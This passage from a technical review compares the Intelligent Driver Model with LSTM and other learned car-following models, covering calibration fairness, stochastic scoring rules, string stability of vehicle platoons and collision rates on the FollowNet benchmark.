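| GRU | 0.841 | 0.856 | 26.15 | 5.1 |
| LSTM | 0.835 | 0.811 | 26.05 | 5.1 |
| LSTM with driving regime | 0.375 | 0.684 | 19.25 | 4.4 |

The plain LSTM's acceleration error was only 8% lower than the IDM's, but its position MSE was 41% lower. The acceleration result alone would suggest that the network was hardly worth training. Zhou and colleagues write that every learned model reduced position error by at least 26% compared with the IDM, but their figures imply reductions of 37% to 56%. The 26% seems to be the regime LSTM's advantage over the plain LSTM.

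A minority of hard-to-predict vehicles accounts for much of the average error. The median prediction loss was 24.5 for the IDM, 12.7 for the plain LSTM and 11.8 for the regime LSTM. For a typical vehicle, switching from the IDM to an LSTM roughly halved the loss, while adding the regime reduced it by only another 7%. The IDM also had a longer tail, with a 95th percentile loss of 218 compared with 96 for the plain LSTM.

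The large drop in acceleration error, from 0.835 to 0.375, may partly reflect the information in the regime label. Zhou and colleagues derive the labels from the follower's own recorded speed. They divide the speed curve into segments, fit a straight line to each, and label the whole segment as acceleration if the line's slope exceeds 0.5 m/s². The label therefore gives the network, but not the IDM, a good deal of information about the value it has to predict. Because the segments come from the complete recording, the label at any moment also depends on what the driver did next.

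How much this matters depends on which labels the network receives during the test. In the published training procedure, another network predicts the current regime from the simulated state. If the test rollouts work the same way, recorded labels can help only at the start. If the network instead receives recorded labels throughout, it keeps getting information about the driving it is supposed to reproduce.

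Zhou and colleagues' simulations of two lines of eight vehicles give another reason to be cautious about the 0.375. The plain LSTM had the lower average acceleration error in both, at 0.306 against 0.339 for the regime LSTM in mild traffic waves and 0.340 against 0.411 in strong ones. The regime LSTM still had the lower average position error in both. The regime label therefore seems to help with position, but its effect on acceleration is inconsistent.

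A cleaner test would compare the regime LSTM with a car-following formula that also uses regimes, on the same vehicles. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) builds regime changes into such a formula and calibrates it on simulator drivers and motorway data. The comparison would separate the effect of the regime label from that of the neural network.

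### Where the networks' advantage comes from

There is only modest evidence for the usual explanation of LSTMs' success, which is their memory. In the driving-regime study, the LSTM's position MSE was only 6% below that of an ordinary recurrent network, which has a much poorer memory. In the shuttle study, a feedforward network given only the gap, the approach rate, and the previous speed and acceleration did better overall than the LSTM.

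Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Context Is Not Enough*, found a somewhat larger effect on the German highD data. Over 10 s, their LSTM-based model had a gap RMSE of 1.38 m, compared with 1.58 m for a feedforward network given a window of past values and 2.42 m for the IDM. All of these networks had some access to the recent past, so we can learn little from these comparisons about how a network with no history would do. They do suggest that the past second or two matters more than how a network stores it.

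Some driver behavior is visible only in that recent past. Hou and colleagues calibrated the IDM and four other formulas on almost two hours of congested driving near Ann Arbor. After calibration, all five had similar gap errors and failed in the same places. Video and pedal data showed that they failed because drivers often took their foot off both pedals and let the car coast, or let the engine pull it forward at walking pace, while the formulas kept adjusting the car's speed to the leader's.

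Unlike the IDM, which has no memory, an LSTM could in principle recognise coasting, because a second of slow, steady deceleration makes another second of it likely. But no model could infer from the leader's motion alone that a driver was reacting to a car about to merge from the next lane, and Hou and colleagues excluded three recordings in which this happened.

Networks may also handle differences between drivers better. Suppose one driver follows at 20 m and another at 35 m, both at the same speed as their leaders. The data then show zero acceleration at both gaps, and a network trained on them can learn to hold either one. An IDM with one preferred gap would speed up or slow down at least one of these drivers. The same problem arises after a lane change. Hou and colleagues found that drivers who entered a lane with a short gap tended to keep their speed, while the formulas predicted immediate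 slowing to restore a safe distance. A network that has learned to keep its speed at short gaps will often score better, but it may also correct its own drift less firmly because it has learned not to brake for a short gap.

Networks can also learn the asymmetry between accelerating and braking mentioned earlier. Zhou and colleagues cite research that found significant asymmetry in 65% of drivers. A formula can include it too, but with more parameters. The review by Zhang and colleagues describes an asymmetric version of Newell's model that needs five extra parameters per driver.

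### Giving the IDM a fair chance

The simplest way to calibrate the IDM is to fit one set of parameters to all drivers. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) calls this the pooled model and notes that it assumes they all behave identically. According to *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, the pooled model can capture only a "population driver".

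An IDM with one set of parameters for all drivers is a weak baseline for a network that can adapt to each driver's recent behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used such a pooled IDM in their highD comparison. The driving-regime study presumably did too, since its test vehicles came from a lane that was not used for calibration. Using parameters that were not fitted to the driver can greatly increase the error, as it did when Kesting and Treiber simulated a Stuttgart driver with another driver's parameters.

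Automated followers help show how much differences between drivers matter, because the same software has no personal habits to average out. The IDM did poorly in the shuttle study, where the follower was automated, but that study had calibrated it on one-step acceleration. *A phase-aware AI car-following model for electric vehicles with adaptive cruise control* (2025) is more informative. It reports a spacing error of 3.43 m for the IDM, 1.14 m for a purely learned model, and 1.83 m for OVRV, a simpler formula that responds to the gap and the speed difference.

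The learned model's error was 67% below the IDM's but only 38% below OVRV's. The learned model therefore kept an advantage even where driver differences should have mattered little, although switching from the IDM to OVRV removed about 70% of the IDM's excess error over it. The five formulas that Hou and colleagues tested on human drivers had errors much closer to one another. The researchers suspect that their error measure contributed to this, because it divided each error by the recorded gap, which pushed every model toward the same behaviour at short distances.

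A comparison can also unfairly favor the IDM if the analyst fits its parameters to the whole of a test trajectory and then measures its error on that same trajectory. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) calibrates the IDM and a newly discovered formula both with separate parameters for each trajectory and with one set per dataset. It reports a spacing RMSE of 0.52 m for the new formula, about 10% below the IDM's. Errors from trajectory-by-trajectory fits show how flexible a formula is, and they can't be compared with a network's errors on unseen vehicles.

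Separate fits also need enough data from each driver. *Strengthening the Case for a Bayesian Approach to Car-following Model Calibration* (2019) predicts that they will perform worse when a driver appears in only one recording, as is normal in motorway footage. One compromise lets some parameters vary between drivers and shares the rest. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, alternates between estimating the individual and shared parameters until the gap error stops falling.

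The fairest comparison would give both models the same information about the driver. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) describes a suitable version of the IDM. It uses the first 2 s of a test trajectory to describe the traffic state, draws 500 sets of IDM parameters from a learned distribution, and simulates the rest of the trajectory with them. The simulated speeds, gaps and approach rates mostly followed the observed distributions, with larger discrepancies at extreme time gaps.

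An LSTM given the same 2 s of history would be a natural comparison. If its position error were still 40% lower, pooling could not explain the difference. Without such a test, it seems reasonable to assume that driver differences account for part of the networks' lead on NGSIM and highD, but the size of that part is unknown.

### When the same situation leads to different responses

Even a model fitted to a single driver cannot be right every time. One of the Ann Arbor drivers stopped 3.5 m behind the leader and later, in the same traffic jam, stopped just over 0.5 m behind. A network could predict both distances only if its inputs differed between the two stops.

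Suppose a few seconds after the lead car brakes, a driver's gap is 20 m half the time and 30 m the other half, depending on whether the driver was paying attention. The single prediction with the lowest average squared error is 25 m, which is wrong by 5 m every time and is a gap this driver never keeps. More training cannot reduce this error unless the model has information about the driver's attention.

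Every model that predicts a single path has a minimum error of this kind. On a filmed motorway, each driver meets each situation only once, so the minimum can't be measured from the recording. The regime LSTM's 4.4 m error could be close to the minimum or far above it. Measuring the minimum requires the same driver to follow the same leader's movements many times. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used such data from 11 drivers, with up to 12 runs each, in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*.

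The alternative is a model with a random component, which produces a different path in each run. The usual scores do not work for such a model. For example, if the true value is equally likely to be 20 m or 30 m, a model that correctly predicts either value with equal probability has a squared error of 0 in half the cases and 100 in the other half, or 50 on average. A model that always predicts 25 m has an average squared error of only 25, so it scores better even though the true value is never 25 m.

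Zhou, Zheng and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the analyst averages the squared errors of the individual runs, the expected score is:

(error of the average path)² + spread of the model's runs + spread of the real driver's runs

The analyst can always lower this score by making the model less random, so calibration removes the variation the model was supposed to reproduce. Scoring only the average of all runs doesn't help, because both models in the example then get 25. Some researchers score only the run closest to the recording. But with enough runs, one will come close by luck, and the amount of randomness that scores best then depends on the number of runs.

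A suitable score has to be lowest, on average, for the true distribution and for no other. The energy score has this property:

energy score = average distance from the runs to the recording − ½ × average distance between two runs

The second part rewards a model for varied runs, but only as far as the variation is realistic. In the example, the model that predicts 20 m or 30 m is on average 5 m from the recorded gap, and two of its runs differ by 5 m on average, so its score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The model that always predicts 25 m scores 5. Lower scores are better, so the model with realistic variation now ranks first. For one quantity at one moment, the same calculation gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The energy score can also be computed for a whole trajectory by treating it as a single point with many coordinates.

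Zhang and colleagues used these scores in their highD study. They added two random terms to the acceleration from the network or the IDM: independent noise, drawn anew at each step, and a deviation that persists, as when a driver brakes a little too gently for a second or so. They then removed the persistent term to measure its contribution. They tested 30 vehicle pairs, running 200 simulations of 10 s for each.

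| Model | Gap RMSE (m), persistent deviations | Gap RMSE (m), independent noise only | Gap energy score, persistent deviations | Gap energy score, independent noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-based network | 1.38 | 4.50 | 5.57 | 11.67 |
| Feedforward network | 1.58 | 3.63 | 7.09 | 10.25 |
| Pooled IDM | 2.42 | 3.09 | 13.08 | 16.86 |

With persistent deviations, the LSTM-based network was clearly the best on both gap RMSE and energy score. With independent noise only, its gap RMSE more than tripled, and the IDM had the lowest gap RMSE but still ranked last on energy score. How randomness was modeled therefore affected gap RMSE more than the choice between a network and a formula did.

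The size of the random errors explains much of the change. Without persistent deviations, the LSTM-based network's acceleration RMSE rose from 0.22 to 0.71 m/s². New random errors of that size every 0.2 s would shift a follower that did not correct for them by about 5.7 m in 10 s. The IDM probably lost less accuracy because it pulls the follower back toward its preferred gap.

The IDM's CRPS for the gap, 3.64 m, is higher than its RMSE, which cannot happen if both scores average over the same individual runs. It is therefore safer to compare models on one score than to compare the scores with each other.

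The repeated runs of the 11 drivers also suggest persistent deviations. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of the IDM, one with independent acceleration noise and one with a randomly varying time gap. Calibrating them with the energy score gave better predictions of unseen runs than the other simulation-based methods, but both still predicted too narrow a range of gaps and missed sustained disturbances. The energy score is not very sensitive to such timing errors, so the paper adds a score that compares the changes between pairs of moments, which can reveal them.

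### Transformers, diffusion models and language models

Newer architectures have not yet changed the comparison with the IDM much. In the shuttle study, a transformer reproduced the shape of the recorded trajectories well, had balanced scores overall, and far outperformed the IDM, but XGBoost and the feedforward network beat the transformer. Favero and Elefteriadou attribute this to the small, noisy dataset, which contained only about 4,000 s of driving.

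Zeng and Yan (2025), in *Explore the Use of Time Series Foundation Model for Car-Following Behavior Analysis*, compare a calibrated IDM with a foundation model pretrained on many other kinds of time series. They score both on acceleration, the measure on which the driving-regime study found the smallest difference between the IDM and a plain LSTM. Their printed IDM formula reverses the sign of the approach term, so a driver closing in on the leader would want a shorter gap. This may be only a misprint, but if the code has the same error, the IDM was unlikely to score well.

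Diffusion models are better suited to human variability. *FollowGen* (2024) starts with random noise in place of the follower's future path and removes the noise in steps, guided by the vehicles' recent motion. Different noise leads to different paths, so one can score the results as a distribution. However, the model generates a whole stretch of the future at once. If the leader did something unexpected during that stretch, a traffic simulator would have to generate the path again.

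Language models can also control the following car. In *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025), the model receives the driving state in a prompt, reasons about the situation and returns an acceleration. It always outputs the most probable answer, so unlike a human driver, it should respond the same way each time it gets the same prompt. The paper considers direct use of such models difficult because they need a lot of computing power, sometimes hallucinate and are hard to analyse mathematically.

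## Testing whether simulated traffic forms jams as real traffic does

The scores so far compare one simulated follower with one recorded driver. A traffic simulator puts hundreds of copies of the model in a line, and a small gap error doesn't guarantee that the line behaves like real traffic. The line may smooth out every disturbance, so that jams never form, or it may amplify light braking at the front until cars fifty places back stop.

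Real congested traffic contains stop-and-go waves, which are patches of slow traffic that move backward along the road as cars join at the back and leave at the front. Treiber and Kesting (2017), in *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity*, found that waves in IDM traffic at 48 km/h pass about 0.6 vehicles per second. With one car every 27.5 m, such a wave moves backward along the road at about 11 km/h.

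These waves can form without an accident or bottleneck. They also appeared in experiments with about 20 cars on a 260 m ring road. Bouadi, Jia and colleagues (2022) used those experiments to calibrate several models in *Stochastic factors and string stability of traffic flow*.

### Local and string stability

The mathematical test applies a small disturbance to steady driving, in which every car has the same constant speed v_e and gap s_e. A model is locally stable if a single follower returns to steady driving behind a leader that holds its speed. It is string stable if the disturbance shrinks as it passes back through a line of vehicles. A model can be locally stable but string unstable, in which case every driver eventually returns to steady driving but first deviates from it a little more than the driver in front did.

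Both properties depend on how strongly the model reacts to small changes. Let f(s, v, Δv) be the acceleration the model returns for gap s, follower speed v and approach rate Δv. The partial derivative f_s is the change in acceleration per metre of extra gap when speed and approach rate stay the same, and f_v and f_Δv are the corresponding derivatives for speed and approach rate.

For local stability, let y be the difference between the actual and the steady gap. If the leader's speed is constant, a small y obeys

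y″ = (f_v + f_Δv) y′ − f_s y

where y′ is the rate of change of y and y″ is the rate of change of y′. A weight on a spring with friction follows the same equation. The spring pulls the gap back to its steady value if f_s > 0, and the friction makes the swings die out if f_v + f_Δv < 0. These are the two conditions for local stability.

For string stability, let the leader's speed rise and fall slightly in a regular wave with angular frequency ω (2π divided by the period). The follower's speed then rises and falls at the same frequency. The ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's is the gain G:

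G² = (f_s² + ω²f_Δv²) / ((f_s − ω²)² + ω²(f_v + f_Δv)²)

The wave shrinks if G is below 1, which a little algebra turns into f_v² − 2f_s + 2f_v·f_Δv + ω² > 0. The ω² term is always positive and is smallest for slow waves, so slow waves are the hardest to damp. A model that damps waves of every period must satisfy

f_v² − 2f_s + 2f_v·f_Δv > 0

A strong response to the gap reduces stability. A driver who watches only the distance speeds up to close a gap and then has to brake hard when nearing the car ahead. Strong responses to speed and to the approach rate improve stability, since f_v and f_Δv are normally both negative and their product is positive.

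### The IDM's threshold

For the IDM, one can work out the condition by hand. Bouadi and colleagues simplify the formula by letting δ grow without limit, so that the desired speed has no influence until the car reaches it. The steady gap is then s_e = s₀ + v_eT, and the derivatives are:

f_s = 2a / s_e

f_v = −2aT / s_e

f_Δv = −(v_e / s_e) √(a/b)

Inserting these into the string condition and multiplying by s_e²/(4a) gives

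s_e < aT² + v_eT √(a/b)

In nearly stationary traffic, v_e is close to zero and s_e is close to s₀, so the condition for string stability reduces to a > s₀/T². With s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s, the threshold is 0.89 m/s². The original IDM paper uses a = 0.73 m/s², which is below the threshold, so slow traffic with these parameters is string unstable. Raising a to 1.5 m/s² makes it stable.

The table gives the left side of the string condition, f_v² − 2f_s + 2f_v·f_Δv, for the full formula with δ = 4 and the other parameters from the earlier worked example. Negative values mean slow waves grow.

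| Steady speed | a = 0.73 m/s² | a = 1.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Near standstill | −0.26 | 2.06 |
| 10 m/s | −0.051 | 0.022 |
| 20 m/s | −0.003 | 0.059 |
| 25 m/s | 0.017 | 0.083 |

With a = 0.73, congested traffic is unstable and fast traffic is stable, which is roughly what drivers experience. The instability is mild. At 10 m/s, only waves with periods longer than about 28 s grow, and a one-minute wave grows by 2.6% per car. This growth compounds, so the wave nearly doubles over 25 cars and would grow about thirteenfold over 100 if the linear formula still held for a wave that large.

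A short time gap T makes the line less stable, since the threshold at low speed depends on T². In their IDM review, Zhou and colleagues say that values of a above 1.5 m/s² make the IDM stable for nearly all plausible values of the other parameters. But with T = 1 s and s₀ = 2 m, the low-speed threshold is 2 m/s². They also list a larger b as stabilising, but b is in the denominator of the condition above, so a larger b should be destabilising, and Bouadi and colleagues found in simulations that it is.

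### Running the same test on a network

An LSTM has derivatives, even though it has no formula that an analyst could differentiate on paper. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *On the string stability of neural network-based car-following models*, developed a general procedure for finding and using these derivatives. They call it EADC, after its steps of estimation, approximation, derivation and calculation.

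The analyst first has to estimate the network's steady states by searching for combinations of speed and gap at which the network returns zero acceleration when the approach rate is zero. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, which adopts the procedure, suggests a grid search. The IDM doesn't require this search because its formula gives its steady states directly.

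A network may have several steady gaps at the same speed. For example, a network trained on the two earlier drivers, who follow at 20 m and 35 m, may return almost no acceleration anywhere between those gaps. Then f_s is close to zero there, and the follower has no preferred gap to return to. Such a network can still pass the string condition, because a weak response to the gap makes the condition easier to meet. The analyst therefore needs to check local stability first.

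Many networks contain units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the slope jumps at zero. The approximation step replaces the network with a smooth function that stays close to it and has derivatives everywhere.

The analyst derives the transfer function (the general form of the gain G above) from this smooth version, and then derives the stability condition from the transfer function. Finally, the analyst uses automatic differentiation to calculate the derivative of the acceleration with respect to each input. Training uses the same technique to find how the error depends on each weight.

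For a feedforward network that receives only the current gap, speed and approach rate, the result is the same three derivatives as for the IDM, and the same inequality applies. An LSTM with a history window needs more. If it receives the three quantities at each of the last ten time steps, a steady state consists of ten identical rows, and there are thirty derivatives. An input from k steps ago acts with a delay of kΔt, so the ten gap derivatives combine into

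F_s(ω) = sum over k of f_s,k · e^(−iωkΔt)

where i is the square root of −1 and the exponential accounts for the delay. F_v and F_Δv have the same form. For short time steps the transfer function is then

G(ω) = (F_s − iωF_Δv) / (F_s − ω² − iω(F_v + F_Δv))

This reduces to the earlier gain when the history is one step long. With a longer history, the slowest waves are not always the hardest to damp, because a delayed response can arrive at the wrong moment for a faster wave. The analyst therefore has to compute the size of G at all frequencies and check that it never exceeds 1.

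Zhang and colleagues applied the procedure to a feedforward network by Mo and colleagues and to the 2018 LSTM by Huang and colleagues. For both networks, the theoretical results agreed completely with simulations. This agreement is good evidence that the procedure works, but it does not show whether either network is stable.

The Knowledge-Informed study trained a small network to imitate accelerations suggested by a language model, and penalised responses to the gap and approach rate that had the wrong sign. The resulting network was locally stable at all of its steady states but also string unstable at all of them, meaning that each car settled after a small disturbance, but the disturbance grew as it passed down the line of cars.

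### Simulating a line of cars

A simpler test is to simulate a line of identical followers, disturb the leader and measure how the disturbance changes as it passes down the line. It needs no derivatives and works for any model, including one with a random component. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* used 100 vehicles that started in steady driving, in one case at 5 m/s. After 6 s the leader braked at 0.5 m/s² for 3 s, then accelerated at the same rate for 3 s and held its original speed. The test recorded each follower's largest departure from the steady speed. In a string-stable line, this departure should shrink from each car to the next, but it did not for the network that had failed the theoretical test.

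The test needs a long line of cars and a long run. A brief dip in speed combines fast and slow oscillations, and even an unstable line usually damps the fast ones. The first few followers may therefore smooth the dip before its slow part starts to grow, so an unstable model can look stable in a test with five cars. At the rate of 0.6 vehicles per second that Treiber and Kesting found, a wave would take nearly three minutes to reach the end of a 100-car line. The simulation above lasted 100 s, so if its waves moved at a similar rate, they would have reached only a little over half of the followers.

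A stable line is the right result only for some purposes. Stability is a design goal for cruise control systems, and a 2023 amendment to a UN regulation made it a requirement for automated lane-keeping systems. Commercial systems have often failed to achieve it. *Review of Learning-based Longitudinal Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhou, Laval and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which existing driver-assistance systems amplified small changes in speed. Some researchers now train networks specifically for string stability, as in *LSTM-Based Centralized/Decentralized Controller Design for Vehicular Platooning* (Nakai, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026).

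Human traffic is often string unstable, so a model of human drivers that damps every wave is unrealistic. When the Knowledge-Informed study varied how heavily training penalised instability, the version with the lowest error on recorded trajectories was still unstable.

### How waves grow behind real drivers

An unstable model isn't necessarily realistic either, because its waves may grow differently from those in real traffic. Motorway recordings make this hard to check, since cars change lanes and the recordings rarely show a wave from its beginning. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, avoided both problems by having 25 cars follow one another along a 3.2 km stretch of suburban road in Hefei, China. The first driver tried to hold a set speed, the others drove normally without overtaking, and GPS devices recorded every car ten times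 per second.

Disturbances grew even though the leader's speed was almost constant. When the leader drove at around 15 km/h, some cars near the back occasionally stopped. At higher speeds, the speed fluctuations at the back exceeded 20 km/h.

Jiang and colleagues measured the growth as the standard deviation of each car's speed over time. From the front of the platoon to the back, this standard deviation rose almost in a straight line when the leader was slow, and concavely when the leader was faster, with each additional car adding less than the one before. *Empirical analysis and simulation of the concave growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2015) found the same concave shape in NGSIM's motorway data, where the measurements from all the datasets fell on a single curve.

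The IDM and the three other traditional models that Jiang and colleagues simulated produced convex curves, in which each car adds more than the one before. String instability alone would be expected to produce this shape, because a fixed percentage of growth per car compounds. The curve can't stay convex forever, since no car can go slower than zero or faster than its top speed, but over 25 cars it clearly differed from the real drivers' curve.

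The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that drivers keep a steady gap at a given speed. One driver travelled at about 25 km/h with a spacing of roughly 15 m for almost three minutes. The spacing then grew to more than 30 m, although the speed hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that drivers may not care about the exact gap as long as it's neither very short nor very long, or that their preferred gap may drift over time. Either explanation would contradict the stability formulas' assumption that each speed has one gap to which the driver returns.

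### Adding randomness to the IDM

Randomness can explain the concave shape. If every driver adds an independent disturbance of the same size and passes on those from the cars ahead unchanged, the variances add up and the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of cars. The fluctuation of the 16th follower is then only twice that of the fourth. Real drivers also amplify or damp the disturbances they receive, and the shape of the curve depends on which effect is larger.

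Jiang and colleagues made the IDM's time gap, T, random. In their version, the 2D-IDM, each driver has a T between 0.5 and 1.9 s and draws a new one about every seven seconds on average. The simulated growth became concave, as in the experiment, and its size also agreed well. In a simulated line of 600 cars, traffic behind a leader at 65 km/h stayed quite stable, while slower leaders produced more frequent jams that formed closer to the front. Jiang and colleagues presented the 600-car result as a prediction for later experiments to check.

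Treiber and Kesting compared three possible causes of traffic waves by fitting the IDM to data from a platoon experiment in China, with only one cause active in the model at a time.

| Cause of the waves | How it works in the model | Growth along the line |
|---|---|---|
| String instability alone | Low value of a; some noise on the leader only | Convex |
| Acceleration noise | Independent random term for every follower | Concave, close to the experiment |
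| Action points | Driver holds one acceleration until the IDM's value has changed enough | Concave, slightly closer |

To fit the experiment with instability alone, the IDM needed a = 0.5 m/s², which Treiber and Kesting consider unrealistically unstable. Without noise on the leader, it produced no fluctuations because nothing disturbed the line of cars. The action points represent drivers who don't adjust the pedal continuously. Their acceleration stays constant for 1 to 20 s and changes once it differs from the IDM's current value by more than a random threshold of up to 1.2 m/s².

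The conclusion held for another car-following formula, so it doesn't depend on details of the IDM. For cars, noise or action points were enough only when the line was close to the stability threshold or slightly unstable, so that disturbances survived long enough to accumulate. For bicycles on a 140 m ring, acceleration noise alone produced fully developed stop-and-go waves in a line that would otherwise have been stable.

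The simulated cars may have been further from the threshold than the paper suggests. The paper puts the threshold at a = 1.25 m/s² for T = 1 s, s₀ = 2 m, b = 2 m/s² and a speed of 30 km/h, but the string condition above gives about 1.95 m/s². If the simulations used the printed parameters, the lines described as marginal were clearly unstable.

The amount of noise probably explains why these results differ from those of Jiang and colleagues, whose standard IDM also included noise but gave a convex curve. Their random accelerations reached only 0.2 m/s². Even if each value lasted a full second, the noise intensity would be less than a twentieth of what Treiber and Kesting needed. Jiang and colleagues also set a to 0.73 m/s², well below the stability threshold of about 1.2 m/s² for their parameters at 30 km/h. This made the traffic strongly unstable, so compounding dominated the effect of the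 weak noise.

Noise also changes the stability condition itself. For random accelerations whose standard deviation grows with the square root of speed, Bouadi and colleagues derived

f_v² − 2f_s + 2f_v·f_Δv > −(μ²/2)(f_v + 2f_Δv)

where μ = σ/(2√v_e) and σ is the strength of the noise. The right side is positive because both derivatives are negative, so a noisy line needs a larger margin than a smooth one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, which means that a line that fails it may still be stable. On a simulated 1,000 m ring, an IDM with a = 1.5 m/s² ran smoothly without noise and developed waves with it.

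They then fitted three formulas, each with and without noise, to three of the ring-road experiments and tested them on two others. The error measure combined the error in speed with the error in each car's speed variation. The noisy versions usually scored better, and the models without noise either missed the waves or made them grow too much. In one of the runs used for fitting, however, the plain IDM had an error of 0.63 and the noisy IDM 0.69, even though the waves in the noisy version looked more like those in the experiment. Choosing by error alone in that run would have meant picking the wrong version for a study of jams.

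These findings also change the textbook explanation of why waves grow, which emphasises that drivers react late. A 2019 analysis of the 25-car experiment, cited in the IDM review by Zhou and colleagues, found that growth depended on the competition between random disturbances and drivers' tendency to match the speed of the car ahead. Reaction delay had a negligible effect.

### What learned models have shown

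*A recurrent neural network based microscopic car following model* (2017) reports that existing neural networks were generally accurate in normal traffic but lost accuracy when traffic oscillated. It proposes a recurrent network to correct this and describes it as able to capture and predict oscillations accurately. *Capturing Car-Following Behaviors by Deep Learning* also uses a network with a memory of earlier driving, and reports that it simulated recorded trajectories significantly more accurately than existing models.

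Memory could help with hysteresis in particular. A driver slowing into a wave often keeps a different gap at, say, 8 m/s than at the same speed while accelerating out of it, so a plot of gap against speed forms a loop instead of a single line. The IDM can produce loops too, because the approach rate is positive on the way in and negative on the way out, but the same few parameters also set its steady gap and its braking. An LSTM can learn a separate response for each direction, and Huang and colleagues designed their 2018 LSTM for this asymmetry.

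Zhou and colleagues later reported that the LSTM with driving regimes reproduced oscillations and the way stop-and-go waves spread.

All of these tests run the model behind a leader whose recorded speed already contains the waves. The simulated followers only have to pass a wave on with roughly the right size and timing, which is easier than producing one. Most LSTMs return a single acceleration for each history, with no randomness. If a line of such followers starts in a steady state behind a leader at constant speed, it will stay there, whether or not that state is stable. The IDM did the same in Treiber and Kesting's simulation without noise. The networks with persistent random deviations described in the previous section would be better candidates for testing whether a model produces waves. Running one behind the leader from the Hefei experiment and plotting the speed variation of all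 25 cars would show whether its waves grow concavely.

*One-parametric bifurcation analysis of data-driven car-following models* comes closer to testing whether networks create jams. It simulated cars driven by neural networks on a ring road and varied the road's length to find where steady flow breaks down. Cars driven by a network trained on field data formed jams when the network's inputs included the speeds and gaps of the two cars ahead as well as the car's own. But the simulated traffic was more regular than the recorded traffic, as expected from a model without random behaviour.

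The study also trained networks on the output of a known car-following formula, so that their behavior could be compared with the formula's. The networks reproduced the formula's transition from free flow to jams well only if the training data covered a wide range of traffic densities, from stable free flow to stable jams. Many recordings made for automated driving lack that range, so they give a network few examples of waves to learn from. According to the review by Zhou and colleagues, the Waymo data contain only light traffic and the Lyft data contain no congestion.

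### When the disturbance is large

The linear conditions apply to small disturbances but don't specify a size limit. For the network trained on field data, the bifurcation study found a subcritical Hopf bifurcation. Near such a transition, steady flow and a jam can both persist on the same ring with the same number of cars. Small disturbances die out, so this metastable traffic passes the linear test, but a large disturbance starts a lasting jam.

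Montanino, Zaccaria and Punzo (2024), in *Nonlinear string stability analysis of car-following models*, measured how often this happens in formula-based models. They drew many sets of parameters, kept those that were stable in a linear analysis, and simulated lines of cars at 10, 15 and 20 m/s behind a leader that braked harder and harder. For one of their two braking patterns, 14 to 17% of the stable IDM lines were metastable. The linear result could fail once the leader braked at about 0.6 m/s², far gentler than ordinary braking for a traffic light. For the Gipps model the threshold was 7 m/s², close to an emergency stop, although up to 67% of its lines were metastable at the lowest speed.

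Nearly all the metastable IDM lines had a time gap T of at most 2/√a, or about 1.6 s when a is 1.5 m/s². To keep an IDM line stable under realistic braking, an analyst should therefore choose a longer time gap than the linear condition requires, or simulate the line under the hardest braking expected. A learned model can only be tested by simulation, because no one has a comparable rule for its thousands of weights.

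The standard IDM also assumes that drivers see the gap and speed without delay. When Montanino and colleagues added a perception delay of at least 1 s, every IDM line that without the delay had passed the linear test amplified the larger disturbances, and almost all of these lines ended in a collision.

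## Testing for collisions

A simulated collision occurs when the gap between the follower and the leader falls below zero. A simulator that only updates positions keeps running after this happens, so the follower can drive through the leader and the run can still end with an ordinary-looking gap error. The analyst therefore has to count collisions separately. If the leader's motion comes from a recording in which the real follower did not crash, every simulated collision is a model error.

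### The FollowNet benchmark

For FollowNet, Chen and colleagues extracted more than 80,000 events in which a vehicle follows the same leader for at least 15 s. The events come from five public sources: highD, NGSIM's I-80 site, Waymo, Lyft and the Safety Pilot Model Deployment. The Safety Pilot, a 2014 US government trial of vehicles that communicate by radio, supplies two datasets, DAS1 and DAS2. Within each dataset, they randomly assigned 70% of the events to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. Because they split the data by event, the same driver may appear in both training and test data.

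The benchmark includes five models. Each receives the gap, the follower's speed and the speed difference, and returns an acceleration. The rollouts last 15 s. Two of the models are formulas, the IDM and the Gazis-Herman-Rothery (GHR) model, the General Motors formula in which the follower responds only to speed differences. A genetic algorithm fitted each formula with a single set of parameters for the average driver. Two others are neural networks, a three-layer feedforward network and an LSTM. The fifth uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method that rewards the simulated driver for staying close to the recorded gap and penalizes it for colliding.

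Chen and colleagues fitted the IDM and both networks to the same target, the squared gap error, so the comparison avoids one common source of unfairness. The table gives that error in m², with the number of collisions in brackets where there were any. The numbers of test events are calculated from the 15% share and the published collision rates.

| Dataset | Test events | GHR | IDM | DDPG | Feedforward | LSTM |
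|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 1,881 | 23.76 | 27.50 | 38.52 | 24.06 (75) | 22.90 (7) |
| DAS1 | 2,499 | 549.72 | 368.95 | 199.41 | 56.01 (291) | 70.69 (274) |
| DAS2 | 3,637 | 119.92 | 138.69 | 89.34 | 24.14 (87) | 22.49 (56) |
| Waymo | 216 | 45.52 | 39.17 | 33.91 | 16.79 (10) | 13.75 (1) |
| NGSIM | 289 | 62.18 | 54.97 | 46.93 | 29.00 (1) | 23.86 (5) |
| Lyft | 3,614 | 178.01 | 104.32 | 86.98 | 26.06 | 25.71 |

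Over all six datasets, the LSTM collided in 343 of about 12,100 events (2.8%), the feedforward network in 464 (3.8%), and the IDM in none.

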